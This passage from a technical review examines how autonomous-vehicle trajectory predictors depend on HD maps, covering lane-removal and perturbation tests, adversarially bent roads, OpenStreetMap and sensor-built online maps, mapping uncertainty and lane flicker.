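
On this measure, motion history seemed to matter about 200 times more than the map for Trajectron++ and over 600 times more for AgentFormer. Disturbing the map produced a median increase of 85.5% for Trajectron++ and apparently 20.5% for AgentFormer. For motion history, the paper reports increases of 17,200% and about 12,600%. It calls these two figures means, but they match the stated ratios only if they are medians.

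Nearly all of this sensitivity came from the latest position and speed, which both predictors use outside the neural network. AgentFormer forecasts positions relative to the vehicle and uses its current state to convert them back to positions on the road. *Trajectron++* (2020) describes a network that forecasts control actions, such as acceleration and steering rate, and then calculates the path that would result. For a car on a straight road, the calculation is:

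$$\hat y(t)=p_0+v_0t+\int_0^t (t-s)\,\hat a(s)\,ds$$

The network supplies only the acceleration *â*. The starting position *p₀* and speed *v₀* come directly from the input. If *p₀* is wrong by 40 metres, every forecast position moves by 40 metres, even if the network's output doesn't change. If the original average error was 0.25 metres (an invented figure), the new one is about 40 metres, an increase of roughly 16,000%. A speed error of 15 metres per second puts the forecast 45 metres off after 3 seconds.

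For Trajectron++, Gibson and colleagues then disturbed the network's inputs but kept the correct starting position and speed in this last calculation. The median increase from disturbing motion history fell to 83.4%, slightly below the 85.5% for the map. The earlier factor of about 200 therefore came almost entirely from the arithmetic in that calculation and is little evidence of what the network had learned. They report no such correction for AgentFormer, so its factor of over 600 probably has the same flaw.

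The near-tie doesn't show that Trajectron++ relies equally on the map and the motion history. Disturbing each input by half its range puts them on a common scale, but it doesn't make the disturbances equally realistic. A tracker that misplaces a car by 40 metres has failed completely, whereas a missing map may be ordinary on a new road. Disturbing the history by 1 metre and removing one lane from the map could produce a quite different ranking.

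The effect of a map disturbance depends on its kind as well as its size. In another test, disturbances of 0.1, apparently chosen to do as much harm as possible, raised the median error by 162% for Trajectron++ and 112% for AgentFormer. Both increases exceeded those from the mixed disturbances of 0.5. So a network can be insensitive to a large change in its map and still be very sensitive to a smaller one.

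Percentages can also exaggerate the practical effect when the original forecast was very accurate. In one example, a disturbed map raised AgentFormer's error by almost 1,000%, from 0.10 to 1.04 metres, but the new error was still smaller than AgentFormer's average error with an intact map in the whole-map test.

### Different scores, different rankings

Removing or disturbing one input at a time leaves all the others in place. If another input contains the same information, the removed one can seem unimportant. A Shapley value, a measure from game theory, instead averages an input's contribution over every combination of the other inputs. For a predictor with only a motion history *h* and a map *m*, the map's value is:

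$$\phi_m=\tfrac12\big[E(\text{neither})-E(m)\big]+\tfrac12\big[E(h)-E(h,m)\big]$$

Here *E* is the error with the inputs in brackets. The whole-map test measures the second difference. The first is the reduction in error from adding the map when there is no history. As an invented example, suppose the error is 20 metres with neither input, 8 with only the map, 2.0 with only history and 1.8 with both. Removing the map from the full input raises the error by 0.2 metres, but the map's Shapley value is 6.1 metres. The smaller number is more useful for planning for a map failure, since the vehicle would normally still have its motion history.

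Shapley values also depend on what replaces a missing input. *You Mostly Walk Alone* (Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) replaced the focal agent's history with a stationary agent's and removed the neighbours entirely. On nuScenes and two pedestrian datasets, history contributed the most and the neighbours almost nothing. The study did not score the map's contribution.

Removing neighbours raised the average error of a modified Trajectron++ by 57% on basketball data, where players constantly react to each other, but caused no measurable increase for the same design on nuScenes. The group trained the predictor separately for each dataset, so the difference reflects both what it had learned and the scenes in the test.

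A different group, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Scene-Aware Explainable Multimodal Trajectory Prediction*, did include the map when they calculated Shapley values for their own predictor on Waymo data. The map ranked first, followed by traffic signs and signals, neighbouring road users and motion history. This is almost the reverse of Gibson and colleagues' first ranking. The group argues that this is because history becomes redundant once the map is available.

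Redundancy alone can't explain why the map ranks above history, because Shapley values divide credit equally between two inputs that contain the same information. The lower part of the ranking may also reflect how the group combined the scores. They used ordinary averages for history and the map, but for neighbours and signals they took the largest contribution in each scene before averaging over the dataset, which favours neighbours and signals over history.

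All of these scores measure changes in accuracy, but a map can improve a forecast in other ways. In the *Trajectron++* retraining experiments, adding the map on nuScenes left accuracy about the same but reduced how many forecasts crossed the road boundary. In a pedestrian scene, the share of forecasts that ran into obstacles fell from 4.6% to 1.0%. MIE based on distance error would be close to zero on nuScenes, even though the map made the forecasts more plausible.

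Averaging over scenes can hide a strong response to the map too. If removing it adds 1.00 metre to the error in half the scenes and subtracts 0.76 metres in the other half (invented figures), the average rises by only 0.12 metres, as it did for AgentFormer. The measure that Jost and colleagues use for disturbed inputs avoids this by ignoring the sign of each change:

$$\text{Abs}(\Delta)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|E_{i,\text{changed}}-E_{i,\text{original}}\right|$$

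This measure gives 0.88 metres in the invented example. It would be a useful addition to the whole-map test, but it still compares errors rather than forecasts, so it would miss a forecast that moved from one wrong road to another equally far from the recorded path.

In published tests, AgentFormer's error rose by 6.4% when its map was removed and by a median of 20.5% when the map was disturbed. These results are compatible, because they come from networks trained on different amounts of data and a false map may do more harm than a missing one. The same disturbance raised Trajectron++'s error by 85.5%, but a disturbance can affect two designs differently and a percentage depends on the error each one started with, so the figures don't show that Trajectron++ relies on maps four times as much as AgentFormer. Each figure describes how one trained predictor responds to one kind and size of change,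 averaged over a particular mix of scenes. Based on the published figures, AgentFormer's final error would rise by 12.4% in a dataset of only the busiest scenes, but by 7.0% in one where every scene had four to eight road users.

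## Bending the road instead of removing it

Bending the road leaves the map complete but moves the path that the predictor should forecast. In *Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere*, Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2021) left the road behind the focal vehicle unchanged and added a turn, a double turn or a ripple to the road ahead. They then checked whether the forecasts stayed on the road.

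The experiments tested three predictors on the first Argoverse dataset. LaneGCN processes the whole lane graph, WIMP bases each forecast on a single lane, and DATF trains with a loss that rewards staying on the road.

### The three bends

Take *x* as the distance ahead of the car and *y* as the distance to the side. The bend moves every map point sideways by an amount that depends on how far ahead it is:

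$$(x,\,y)\;\rightarrow\;(x,\;y+f(x-b))$$

The group set *b* to 5 metres and made *f* zero for negative values, so the road starts to bend 5 metres in front of the car. Other vehicles beyond that point shift with the road.

For a smooth turn, *f* is a power curve that continues as a straight line after a set distance. In the group's illustration, *f*(*u*) = 0.002*u*³ for the first 10 metres. By that point the road has moved 2 metres sideways, and it continues at about 31 degrees to its original direction. A double turn subtracts a copy of the same curve that starts 10 metres later, so the road ends parallel to its original course, 6 metres to the side. The ripple is a cosine wave that swings the road 12 metres sideways and back over 59 metres.

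A car might be going too fast for the new bend, so Bahari and colleagues applied the standard limit for a flat curve:

$$v_{\max}=\sqrt{\mu g R}$$

Here *R* is the radius of the tightest part of the road, *g* is gravity and *μ* is the friction between tyres and road, which they set to 0.7. If the car's past speed exceeds the limit, they reduce it. The illustrated turn has a minimum radius of about 13 metres, which gives a limit of 9.3 metres per second. The car in the invented example approaches at 10 metres per second, so they would need to slow its history by about 7%.

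This limit depends on tyre grip rather than comfort. Most drivers would take such a bend well below the limit and would already be braking 5 metres away, but the slowed history shows no extra braking. The scenes are therefore drivable but somewhat unnatural. The formula also narrows the lanes, because it moves points only sideways. A lane 3.5 metres wide shrinks to about 3.0 metres where the road runs at 31 degrees, which makes it slightly easier to leave the road.

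### Off-road forecasts on bent roads

For each scene and predictor, the group searched through up to 60 bends and kept the one that put the most forecast points off the road. The table gives the share of scenes in which at least one forecast point was off the road.

| Predictor | Original road | Smooth turn | Double turn | Ripple | Worst of all bends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneGCN | 1% | 40% | 60% | 62% | 66% |
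| WIMP | 1% | 46% | 50% | 58% | 63% |
| DATF | 2% | 77% | 76% | 80% | 82% |
| Rule-based lane follower | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The 66% for LaneGCN means that in two-thirds of the scenes, at least one bend caused it to forecast points off the road. A bend picked at random would do so less often. On average, 23% of its forecast points were off the road, or about a third of the points in the scenes where it failed.

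These rates include scenes in which failure was almost impossible, such as those with a stationary car. Excluding these scenes raises the last column to 81% for LaneGCN, 82% for WIMP and 99% for DATF.

The ranking of the three is less certain. Bahari and colleagues scored LaneGCN on its most probable mode, but they scored WIMP and DATF on the mode closest to the true path because those two don't output probabilities. Picking the closest mode uses hindsight and probably makes WIMP and DATF look better.

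The search found some weaknesses that the networks share. Among the scenes where LaneGCN predicted a path off the road, WIMP also failed in 61% and DATF in 82%.

The test included a lane follower, which steers along the centre of the lane within the physical limits of a car, to check that the bent roads are drivable. Its off-road rate of 0% shows that they are. The speed limit helped keep the roads drivable. Among cars that had been going too fast, the lane follower left the road in 1% of scenes with the limit and 3% without it.

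The group also looked for similar roads in map data from New York, Paris, Hong Kong and New Mexico. LaneGCN's forecasts left the road at some of these places but not others. The examples show that such roads exist, but the group didn't report how often LaneGCN failed on them.

Sharper bends caused more failures. LaneGCN's failure rate was 8% for the weakest bends and 66% for the full range. The 8% is poor evidence that LaneGCN follows gentle curves, because a forecast that went straight ahead would often still be on the road. At the weakest setting of the illustrated turn, the road shifts less than 2 metres sideways over the car's first 30 metres.

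Further training on a mixture of original and bent roads cut LaneGCN's worst-case rate from 66% to 46%, with no loss of accuracy on the original roads. The test used the same three kinds of bend as the training, so the improvement may be smaller on roads with other shapes.

### Does the network neglect the map?

Bahari and colleagues speculate that a network can achieve a low training error while making little use of the lanes, because a car's past motion is usually enough to predict its future motion. A car in the middle of a turn is already turning, and a car on a straight road usually keeps going straight. On their account, bending the road removes this shortcut because past motion no longer indicates what comes next.

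It fits the MFTP experiments, also on Argoverse, in which training without a map raised the error only slightly.

If the idea is right, forecasts should hardly change when the road bends, and a network without the history should have to use the map. Hallgarten, Kisa and colleagues (2023) examined both predictions in *Stay on Track*. In the scenes they inspected, ordinary predictors' forecasts barely moved with the road, as expected. To test the second prediction, they trained one version of LaneGCN with no history and another with the history missing from half of its training samples.

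The table gives the average error of the best forecast on original roads, then the off-road probability, which is the total probability of forecasts with at least one point off the road. The last three rows include versions that measure motion along the lane and two baselines that assume constant acceleration.

| Predictor | minADE, original (m) | Off-road, original | Smooth turn | Double turn | Ripple |
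|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneGCN | 0.65 | 0.7% | 38% | 64% | 61% |
| LaneGCN, history missing from half of training | 0.66 | 0.7% | 46% | 60% | 57% |
| LaneGCN, no history | 0.98 | 1.0% | 55% | 69% | 68% |
| LaneGCN, lane coordinates | 0.74 | 1.1% | 3.1% | 3.5% | 2.9% |
| Constant acceleration, no map | 2.66 | 14.5% | 58% | 58% | 62% |
| Constant acceleration, lane coordinates | 2.41 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.1% | 0.0% |

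Removing the history made LaneGCN leave the road more often on every kind of bend. Omitting the history from half the training samples helped a little on double turns and ripples but hurt on smooth turns. So the second prediction failed, at least in this simple form.

One possible reason is that the input still reveals the car's direction after the history is removed. Predictors commonly receive the map in coordinates centred on the car, with one axis pointing straight ahead. Most cars in Argoverse go straight, so a network without history can still do fairly well by forecasting motion along that axis. A network trained on this data may therefore learn to make little use of the map, whether or not it receives the history.

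On double turns and ripples, LaneGCN's off-road probability was about the same as that of the constant-acceleration baseline, which has no map. Some of the baseline's forecasts brake hard and may stop before the bend, which would lower its off-road probability. LaneGCN's forecasts were also much closer to the bent path, with a minADE of 2.4 metres on double turns compared with 4.1 metres for the baseline. LaneGCN probably made some use of the map, but far too little to keep its forecasts on the road.

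*Path Diffuser* (Lee, Karthikeyan and colleagues, 2025) describes a traffic generator that had similar trouble, although it uses no history. It creates vehicle trajectories from a map and each vehicle's starting state. Without a set of candidate paths that follow the lanes, it often generated straight paths across bent roads, and the average distance from the lane centre at the end of a trajectory rose from 1.25 to 1.90 metres when the road bent. With the candidates, that distance rose only from 1.37 to 1.52 metres.

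Lee and colleagues attribute the straight lines to the compressed form in which their system stores trajectories, so the lines may not come from neglecting the map. They also steered trajectories towards the nearest candidate during generation, which accounts for some of the benefit.

A low off-road rate can be misleading. In their results, the lowest rate on bent roads, 5.0%, came from a baseline whose vehicles mostly stayed in place.

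### Measuring motion along the lane

The fourth row of the table shows the remedy that worked for Hallgarten and colleagues. They expressed each position in Frenet coordinates, which give the distance along a lane's centreline and the offset to one side of it. A car that keeps the same offset in these coordinates follows a bend in the road, whereas a car that continues straight ahead in ordinary coordinates leaves the road at the bend.

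Their method wraps an existing predictor. It finds the lane the car is in, extends it to 110 metres and makes a separate copy for each branch. It converts the whole scene into the coordinates of each copy, runs the predictor once per copy, and converts the results back. It then selects six trajectories, skipping any that end within a metre of one already chosen. The network keeps the same design but has to be retrained in the new coordinates.

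On double turns, the wrapper cut the off-road probability from 64% to 3.5% for LaneGCN and from 67% to 3.7% for MultiPath++, another predictor. But it had an equally large effect on the constant-acceleration baseline, which has no network to train. The conversion alone is therefore enough to keep forecasts on the road, so LaneGCN's improvement is weak evidence that the network learned to use the map better.

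Staying on the road is also much easier than forecasting well. On original roads, the lane-following baseline almost never left the road, but its average error was more than three times that of LaneGCN with the wrapper. The wrapper raised LaneGCN's average error on these roads by 14%.

Penalizing off-road forecasts during training had a smaller effect. In *A Multi-Loss Strategy for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction*, Rahimi and Alahi (2024) added a penalty that grows with a forecast's distance from the drivable area. It applies to all six forecasts, not only the one closest to the recorded path.

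They measured the result with the same kind of distance-based score, but averaged it over bends of different types and strengths, so their figures aren't comparable with the percentages above. On Argoverse 2, the score for a predictor called Wayformer rose from 0.68 on original roads to 4.16 on bent ones without the penalty, and from 0.28 to 1.69 with it. The penalty lowered both scores by about 59%, but bending the road still multiplied the score by about six.

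### Keeping forecasts between the road's edges

A newer design builds the edges of the road into the output. Abouelazm, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Boundary-Guided Trajectory Prediction for Road Aware and Physically Feasible Autonomous Driving*, first search the lane graph for every direction the car may legally take. For each direction, they trace the left and right edges of the group of lanes that lead there. The network then chooses a path between the two edges:

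$$p_j=w_j\,l_j+(1-w_j)\,r_j,\qquad 0\le w_j\le 1$$

Here *l* and *r* are matching points on the left and right edges, taken every metre along the road, and *w* is a weight that the network predicts. A weight of 0.5 puts the path midway between the edges. The network also predicts the car's acceleration, and a steering rule turns the path and acceleration into a trajectory that a real car could drive. Because the edges enclose all the lanes in one direction, the path can include a lane change without switching to another lane's coordinates.

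Abouelazm and colleagues compared this design with HPTR, the predictor they had built it from, on 100 Argoverse 2 scenes. They applied each type of bend 18 times at different strengths.

| Predictor | Original road | Smooth turn | Double turn | Ripple | All bends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPTR | 1.5% | 29.5% | 51.5% | 61.0% | 66.0% |
| With road boundaries | 0.17% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.34% | 1.0% |

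HPTR's 66% matches LaneGCN's 2021 figure by coincidence, since it is a share of trajectories and the earlier test scored one forecast per scene. The 0.17% is consistent with one failure in 600 trajectories, or six trajectories for each of 100 scenes. A more recent predictor with a complete map still failed on bent roads, and constraining its output almost eliminated the failures. The group traced the few that remained to small errors from smoothing the edges.

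The boundaries somewhat reduced accuracy on ordinary roads. minADE over six forecasts rose from 0.88 to 0.95 metres and the miss rate rose from 26% to 30%, although the final error of the most probable forecast fell slightly, from 5.60 to 5.51 metres.

Success on bent roads may not carry over to missing lanes, because both designs rely on lanes to define where a car can go. Most of the wrapper's remaining off-road forecasts occurred because it had failed to identify a lane, for example when a car had just passed the point where the lane branched off. The network could partly compensate by forecasting a path away from its reference lane. The boundary method failed to find usable edges in 0.28% of Argoverse 2 scenarios, partly because the map lacked lane information.

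Neither group tested the effect of deleting lanes. However, PRIME also generates its trajectories in lane coordinates, and its error rose severalfold when Li and colleagues dropped map locations near the true path. A predictor that ranks near the top on bent roads could therefore rank near the bottom when lanes are removed.

### What bent roads reveal about deleted lanes

A forecast that doesn't change when the road is bent is usually wrong, but the same unchanged forecast could pass as robust in a lane-removal test. In the extreme case, a predictor that only extrapolates the motion history would make the same forecasts however many lanes a researcher deleted, because it never uses them.

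*ControlledShifts* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) found a similar result with data from real roads. Predictors were trained on part of the Waymo dataset and tested on road layouts held out of training. These layouts were mostly long, straight corridors, so the test measured the effect of unfamiliar layouts rather than sharp bends. The final error of four predictors that used the map and traffic rose by 8% to 37%, while the error of a simple network that received only the car's own history fell by 5%.

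That network was the most stable of the five and by far the least accurate, with a final error of 7.68 metres on the new layouts, compared with 2.93 metres for Wayformer. Navarro and colleagues write that a weak predictor may degrade little because it "had little to lose".

Bending and deleting the same lane in the same scene would help to interpret a forecast that stays the same after the deletion. In the single-route scene from the 2022 XHGP experiment, removing the lanes on the car's path changed the forecasts only slightly. Forecasts that followed a bend in those lanes would have shown that XHGP used the lanes when they were present and something else when they were missing. If the bend had not changed the forecasts either, XHGP probably wasn't using the lanes even when they were present.

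Forecasts are easier to score when the road is bent than when it is removed, because the edited map still shows where the road goes. Hallgarten and colleagues applied the same formula to the lanes and the recorded future path, which gave them a new path to compare the forecasts with. Researchers can also bend the drivable area this way and count the forecast points that fall outside it.

The right speed is less certain, because a real driver might slow down more than the car in the adjusted recording. Hallgarten and colleagues acknowledge that their constructed path makes the distance errors less reliable. The off-road rate doesn't depend on that path, but it doesn't detect forecasts that brake too early and stay on the road.

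If the right-turn lane at the invented intersection bends by 31 degrees, a car that turns right should follow the new curve. Deleting the lane doesn't produce a new path, so before researchers can score the forecast, they have to specify whether a detector missed the lane or a road crew closed it.

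## Lanes that go missing in practice

A detector that misses a lane leaves the map with too few lanes, and lane-removal tests reproduce this error. They don't reproduce the error that roadworks usually cause, where the map still shows a closed lane until someone updates it.

### How often mapped roads change

Most public driving datasets can't show how predictors cope with an outdated map, because their maps match their roads. Lambert and Hays (2021), in *Trust, but Verify*, point out that nuScenes and Argoverse contain no real map changes. They searched thousands of hours of driving by a test fleet in six US cities for places where the road no longer matched the map. They divided each city into squares 30 metres wide and estimated how many had a change to a crosswalk or the lanes within five months.

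The share ranged from 0.07% in Palo Alto to 0.68% in Pittsburgh. At Pittsburgh's rate, 5% of squares would be wrong after about three years if nobody updated the map. The mildest condition in the 2022 XHGP test removed 5% of the lanes, but many real changes only move a lane or repaint a crosswalk.

Lambert and Hays estimate the chance of meeting a changed square at about 1 in 18,000. If a car enters a new square every 30 metres, it meets a changed one roughly every 540 kilometres, so a fleet would meet them routinely even though a single driver rarely would. These figures exclude motorways and count only lasting changes on ordinary city streets. Lambert and Hays describe temporary changes, such as roadworks, as far more frequent in cities.

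### Robotaxis in closed freeway lanes

Waymo recalled robotaxis in 2026 after some failed to recognize temporary changes to the road. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, describes six events in Phoenix in April in which the robotaxis drove past signs for closed ramps and into freeway construction zones that had been planned in advance. Jacobs, in *Waymo is recalling almost 3,900 robotaxis for driving into freeway construction zones*, adds that on May 18 seven vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction.

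The stated defect is that the software failed to recognize the construction zone or prioritized avoiding other hazards. The case is evidence that a system misread a changed road, but it doesn't show that an outdated map caused the error, because the stated defect doesn't establish whether the vehicles' maps showed the closures. It also concerns the robotaxis' own driving, not their forecasts of other cars. A predictor with an outdated map would face a related problem, though. Drivers merge out of a closed lane, but a predictor whose map still shows the lane open could forecast that they will continue straight.

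### Roads without an HD map

Many roads have never had an HD map. Schmidt, Jordan and colleagues doubt that such maps will ever cover the world, because complex junctions and worn or hidden markings still require manual work (*Exploring Navigation Maps for Learning-Based Motion Prediction*, 2023). Existing maps can also go out of date. Liao, Doshi and colleagues describe how construction on their San Diego campus changed the road network and made their HD map obsolete (*OSM vs HD Maps*, 2023).

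Both groups tried OpenStreetMap instead, which records roads rather than lanes, so a single line may stand for several lanes. They trained separate networks with no map, with OpenStreetMap and with an HD map. HiVT, one of the two predictors they used, combines traffic and map information through attention. The table gives minFDE over six forecasts, in metres.

| Predictor and data | No map | OpenStreetMap | HD map |
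|---|---|---|---|
| LaneGCN, Argoverse, 3 s | 1.28 | 1.21 | 1.08 |
| HiVT, Argoverse, 3 s | 1.24 | 1.15 | 1.03 |
| HiVT, Argoverse 2, 6 s, map within 100 m | 4.12 | 3.23 | 1.93 |
| HiVT, Argoverse 2, 6 s, map within 125 m | 4.12 | 2.24 | 1.88 |

In the first three rows, OpenStreetMap provided 35% to 43% of the improvement that an HD map did. Schmidt and colleagues then trained their networks to imitate a teacher with an HD map, much as MFTP's developers did. This lowered the errors to 1.17 metres for LaneGCN and 1.09 metres for HiVT. Most of HiVT's gain came from enlarging the network, which lowered its error to 1.11 metres without a teacher.

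The last row is harder to explain. Extending the map by 25 metres cut the error by 31% with OpenStreetMap but by only 3% with the HD map. Liao and colleagues suggest that a sparse map benefits more from a wider view. But a car must average 60 kilometres per hour to cover 100 metres in 6 seconds, so few cars in city traffic would reach the added area. Chance differences between training runs may explain part of the gain.

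The lack of lanes matters most at intersections. After reviewing more than 1,000 scenes, Liao and colleagues found little difference between the HD map and OpenStreetMap on straight or curved roads. In their intersection example, a car stood on the left of the road, and the version with the HD map predicted a turn. The OpenStreetMap version did not, because its data had no label marking the intersection.

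### Maps drawn from the vehicle's own sensors

A vehicle can also build an online map from its cameras and laser scanners as it drives. In *VectorMapNet*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2023) describe a network that first locates road boundaries, lane dividers and crossings, then draws each as a polyline, point by point. They supplied its maps to mmTransformer, a predictor that can work with or without a map. The predictor received 1 second of motion history from nuScenes and made six forecasts of the next 3 seconds.

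| Map given to the predictor | minADE₆ (m) | minFDE₆ (m) | Miss rate₆ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.909 | 1.577 | 19.6% |
| Built from sensors | 0.826 | 1.477 | 18.2% |
| True map | 0.779 | 1.390 | 18.0% |

The sensor-built map had many errors but still provided 64% of the true map's improvement in minADE and 53% of its improvement in minFDE. VectorMapNet's mean average precision on nuScenes ranged from 34% to 54%, depending on its sensors and training.

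The predictor had probably adapted to those errors. Predicting without a map raised minADE by only 17%, which suggests that Liu and colleagues trained a separate network for each row instead of swapping the maps given to a single trained network.

Online maps also contain errors that deletion does not imitate. VectorMapNet draws lines in places its cameras can't see, inferring them from the rest of the scene, and it doesn't enforce consistency between frames. The reference map has gaps too. In one scene, VectorMapNet correctly found two crossings that the annotators had missed.

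### Telling the predictor how uncertain the map is

A predictor normally treats a lane line seen clearly at 5 metres and one inferred at 40 metres as equally reliable. Several groups have therefore made the mapping network output a spread for each point as well as a position. In a 2024 method by Xunjiang Gu and colleagues, each point has separate spreads for its *x* and *y* coordinates, and the predictor receives both.

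Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into Mapping Uncertainty for Mapless Trajectory Prediction*, asked when this helps. They sorted nuScenes scenes by how much the automated vehicle's own turning changed:

$$\Delta\theta=|\theta_{\text{past}}-\theta_{\text{future}}|$$

Here *θ* is the angle the vehicle turned during the past 2 seconds or the next 2. The difference between the two angles is near zero on a straight road or in a steady bend. It is large when a vehicle that has been going straight begins to turn.

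In 52% of scenes the difference was below 1, apparently in degrees. In those scenes, including the uncertainty raised minADE from 0.3466 to 0.3490 metres. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a reason to leave the uncertainty out, but the increase is about 2 millimetres, which is closer to no benefit than to harm. In scenes with larger differences, including the uncertainty reduced the error, which fits WIMP's results in scenes whose history did not reveal the coming turn.

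A vehicle can't calculate *Δθ* while driving, because the formula requires data from the future. Zhang and colleagues instead run the predictor twice, with and without the uncertainty, and a small gating network weights the two sets of forecasts according to their shapes. The forecasts made without the uncertainty received an average weight of 0.82 in steady driving and 0.37 in other driving.

They also linked the errors in *x* and *y*. The position of a diagonal road edge may be uncertain along its length but well known across it, and two separate spreads can't express that. For HiVT with maps from MapTR, a network that draws maps from camera images, minFDE changed as follows:

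| Uncertainty given to HiVT | minFDE₆ (m) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.840 |
| Separate spreads for *x* and *y* | 0.805 |
| Separate spreads, with the gate | 0.786 |
| Linked spreads | 0.781 |
| Linked spreads, with the gate | 0.740 |

The best-known figure from this work, an improvement of up to 23.6%, is the fall in DenseTNT's miss rate from 20.8% with the 2024 method to 15.9%. The 2024 method had made DenseTNT worse than it was with the plain map and no uncertainty, when its miss rate was 17.2%. The improvement over the plain map is therefore 7.5%.

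Gogoi, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Matters*, extended the links to all the points on a line. If a badly calibrated camera shifts one point of a lane divider to the left, it probably shifts the neighbouring points too. Treating the points as independent implies jagged lanes that no road has. For a line whose points have 2*N* coordinates in total, a full table of links between them has 2*N* × 2*N* entries, and attempts to predict it directly made training unstable. Gogoi and colleagues used a compact form:

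$$\Sigma = D+\kappa LL^{\mathsf T}$$

*D* holds the independent noise in each coordinate. *L* has 24 columns, each describing a way the whole line can be wrong together, such as a sideways shift or a different curvature. The factor *κ* starts at zero and grows during training, so the network learns the simple part first. With 100 coordinates, *D* and *L* together take 2,500 numbers instead of 10,000. The predictor receives *D* and *L* for every point, along with the mapper's confidence that the line exists.

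The table gives results for HiVT with maps from a version of MapTR that also draws lane centrelines.

| Map given to HiVT | minADE₆ (m) | minFDE₆ (m) | Miss rate₆ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online, no uncertainty | 0.379 | 0.782 | 8.5% |
| Online, independent points | 0.366 | 0.739 | 7.6% |
| Online, linked points | 0.342 | 0.665 | 5.6% |
| True map | 0.336 | 0.653 | 5.4% |

With linked points, minADE came within 2% of the result with the true map. Knowing the uncertainty accounts for only part of this improvement. Training the mapper this way also raised the map's mean average precision from 52% with independent points to 59%, and the confidence score contributed too. In a test with the original MapTR, a better way of feeding that score to HiVT produced about a third of the total reduction in minADE.

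The confidence score is more relevant to missing lanes than the spread, which describes where a line might be and so can't represent one that is absent. A low score can indicate to the predictor that a mapped lane may not exist, but a lane that the mapper never outputs has neither a score nor a spread.

### Lanes that flicker

Online maps also change while the road stays the same. In *Stability Under Scrutiny*, Shan, Li and colleagues (2025) compared 42 mapping models and variants on nuScenes. They took pairs of frames, up to two frames apart, and matched the lines in both to the same true map element. They then scored whether the element was detected consistently, how far it moved and how much its curvature changed. Each element's score is its detection score times a weighted average of the other two, and the stability score is the average over all elements.

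When two frames are compared, an element that appears in only one of them scores 0.5 for detection, and any other element scores 1. MapTR averaged 91.2%, so about 18% of the elements compared had appeared or vanished. For StreamMapNet, which carries information from frame to frame, the share was about 7%. Flicker also accumulates across frames. For MapTRv2, it rose from 17% of elements to 35% when the two frames could be ten apart.

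Accuracy is a poor guide to stability. Adding information from earlier frames to MapTR raised its mean average precision from 44% to 51%, but the share of flickering elements also rose, from 18% to 23%. However, the detection score gives a 1 to any element missed in both frames, so a lane that stays hidden behind a parked lorry counts as perfectly stable.

Shan and colleagues show in three scenes how these changes can affect forecasts and plans. In the first, the car in front hides an intersection, and the automated vehicle forecasts that this car will turn left. One frame later the intersection is visible and the forecast changes. In the second, flickering lane dividers make a neighbouring car's lane change look like a collision course. In the third, the road edge to the right of the car in front disappears for one frame. The automated vehicle plans to overtake on that side, then abandons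 the plan when the edge returns.

These scenes show how a flickering map could cause trouble, but not how often it does. The benchmark scores the maps and does not measure how far a forecast moves when a lane disappears.

### What a realistic removal test would copy

In practice, missing lanes cluster behind obstacles, whereas random deletion scatters them. At 80% lane recall, random deletion removes a whole 60-metre route in about one case in 600. If the segments of a route always vanished together, this would rise to one case in five. Real gaps lie between these extremes, so random deletion may greatly understate how often a predictor loses the route it needs.

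A more realistic test would work out which lanes the vehicle's sensors could detect past the other road users in the recording, then delete the remaining lanes and their links while keeping those road users in the scene. The vehicle that hides a lane may also be the lead vehicle, so a forecast of slowing behind it could result from either the missing lane or the lead vehicle. Random deletion breaks this connection between missing lanes and nearby traffic.

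The test would also need incorrect lanes. *Mind the map!* (2023), which studies how old maps can help a vehicle draw new ones, simulates an outdated map by deleting half the lane dividers and crossings, adding false crossings equal to half of those that remain, and slightly warping the result. A map with 100 crossings would end up with 75, of which 25 are false. In a second version, each map has a 50% chance of staying correct, since much of a real map does not change.

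Removing half the dividers does far more damage than Lambert and Hays measured, so it is better suited to a stress test than to estimating everyday performance. A more realistic test of an outdated map would change a few places completely and leave the rest alone. It would sometimes keep a closed lane in the map instead of deleting an open one. The drive would have to be recorded after the road changed, so that the cars in it respond to the new road.

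Tests should also remove lanes for realistic lengths of time. A lane hidden by a parked lorry should stay missing until the vehicle has a view past it, while a flickering lane should drop out for a frame or two. Researchers would then run the predictor on successive frames and compare its forecasts for the same future moment. This would reveal a forecast that switches from a right turn to straight ahead and back within a second, which a test on single frames can't detect.

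The most direct way to test how errors in online maps affect a predictor is to run a real mapper on recorded drives and give its maps to a predictor trained on HD maps, without retraining. Gogoi and colleagues trained their predictor on the mapper's output, and Liu and colleagues probably did the same, so their small losses in accuracy show what a predictor can learn to tolerate. Testing predictors trained on HD maps and predictors trained on online maps with the same online maps would separate the effect of missing information from that of unfamiliar input.

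## What lane removal shows about reliance on the map

Researchers usually infer from lane-removal tests that if removing a lane changes the forecast, the predictor relies on that lane. Carrasco Limeros and colleagues reasoned this way when they concluded that XHGP relies heavily on lane information. Liu and colleagues built the same inference into Map Information Effectiveness, reading a larger score directly as more dependence on the map.

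Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, trace this kind of reasoning to the philosopher John Stuart Mill's method of difference. If two situations differ in only one respect, and an outcome occurs in only one of them, that difference is at least part of the cause. They found the same principle behind 26 methods for explaining machine-learning models.

Applied to a lane, the argument needs two premises:

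- Removing the lane takes away its information and changes nothing else.
- The forecast changes more than it would if researchers removed some other lane, or simply ran the predictor again.

The reverse argument infers that a predictor does not use a lane because removing the lane leaves the forecast unchanged. This requires a different premise, that nothing else in the input can take the lane's place. Any of the three premises can be false.

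The conclusion also depends on how the test is designed. According to Covert and colleagues, three choices define any removal test: how to remove the input, which behaviour to measure, and how to combine the effects of several removals. The XHGP experiments measured two behaviours, the error over a whole dataset in the recall table and the forecasts themselves in the four scenes. "Reliance" therefore means how much the output depends on an input under a particular kind of change.

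### Reactions to the gap itself

A predictor trained on complete maps may react to the hole in the map and not to the loss of what the lane showed.

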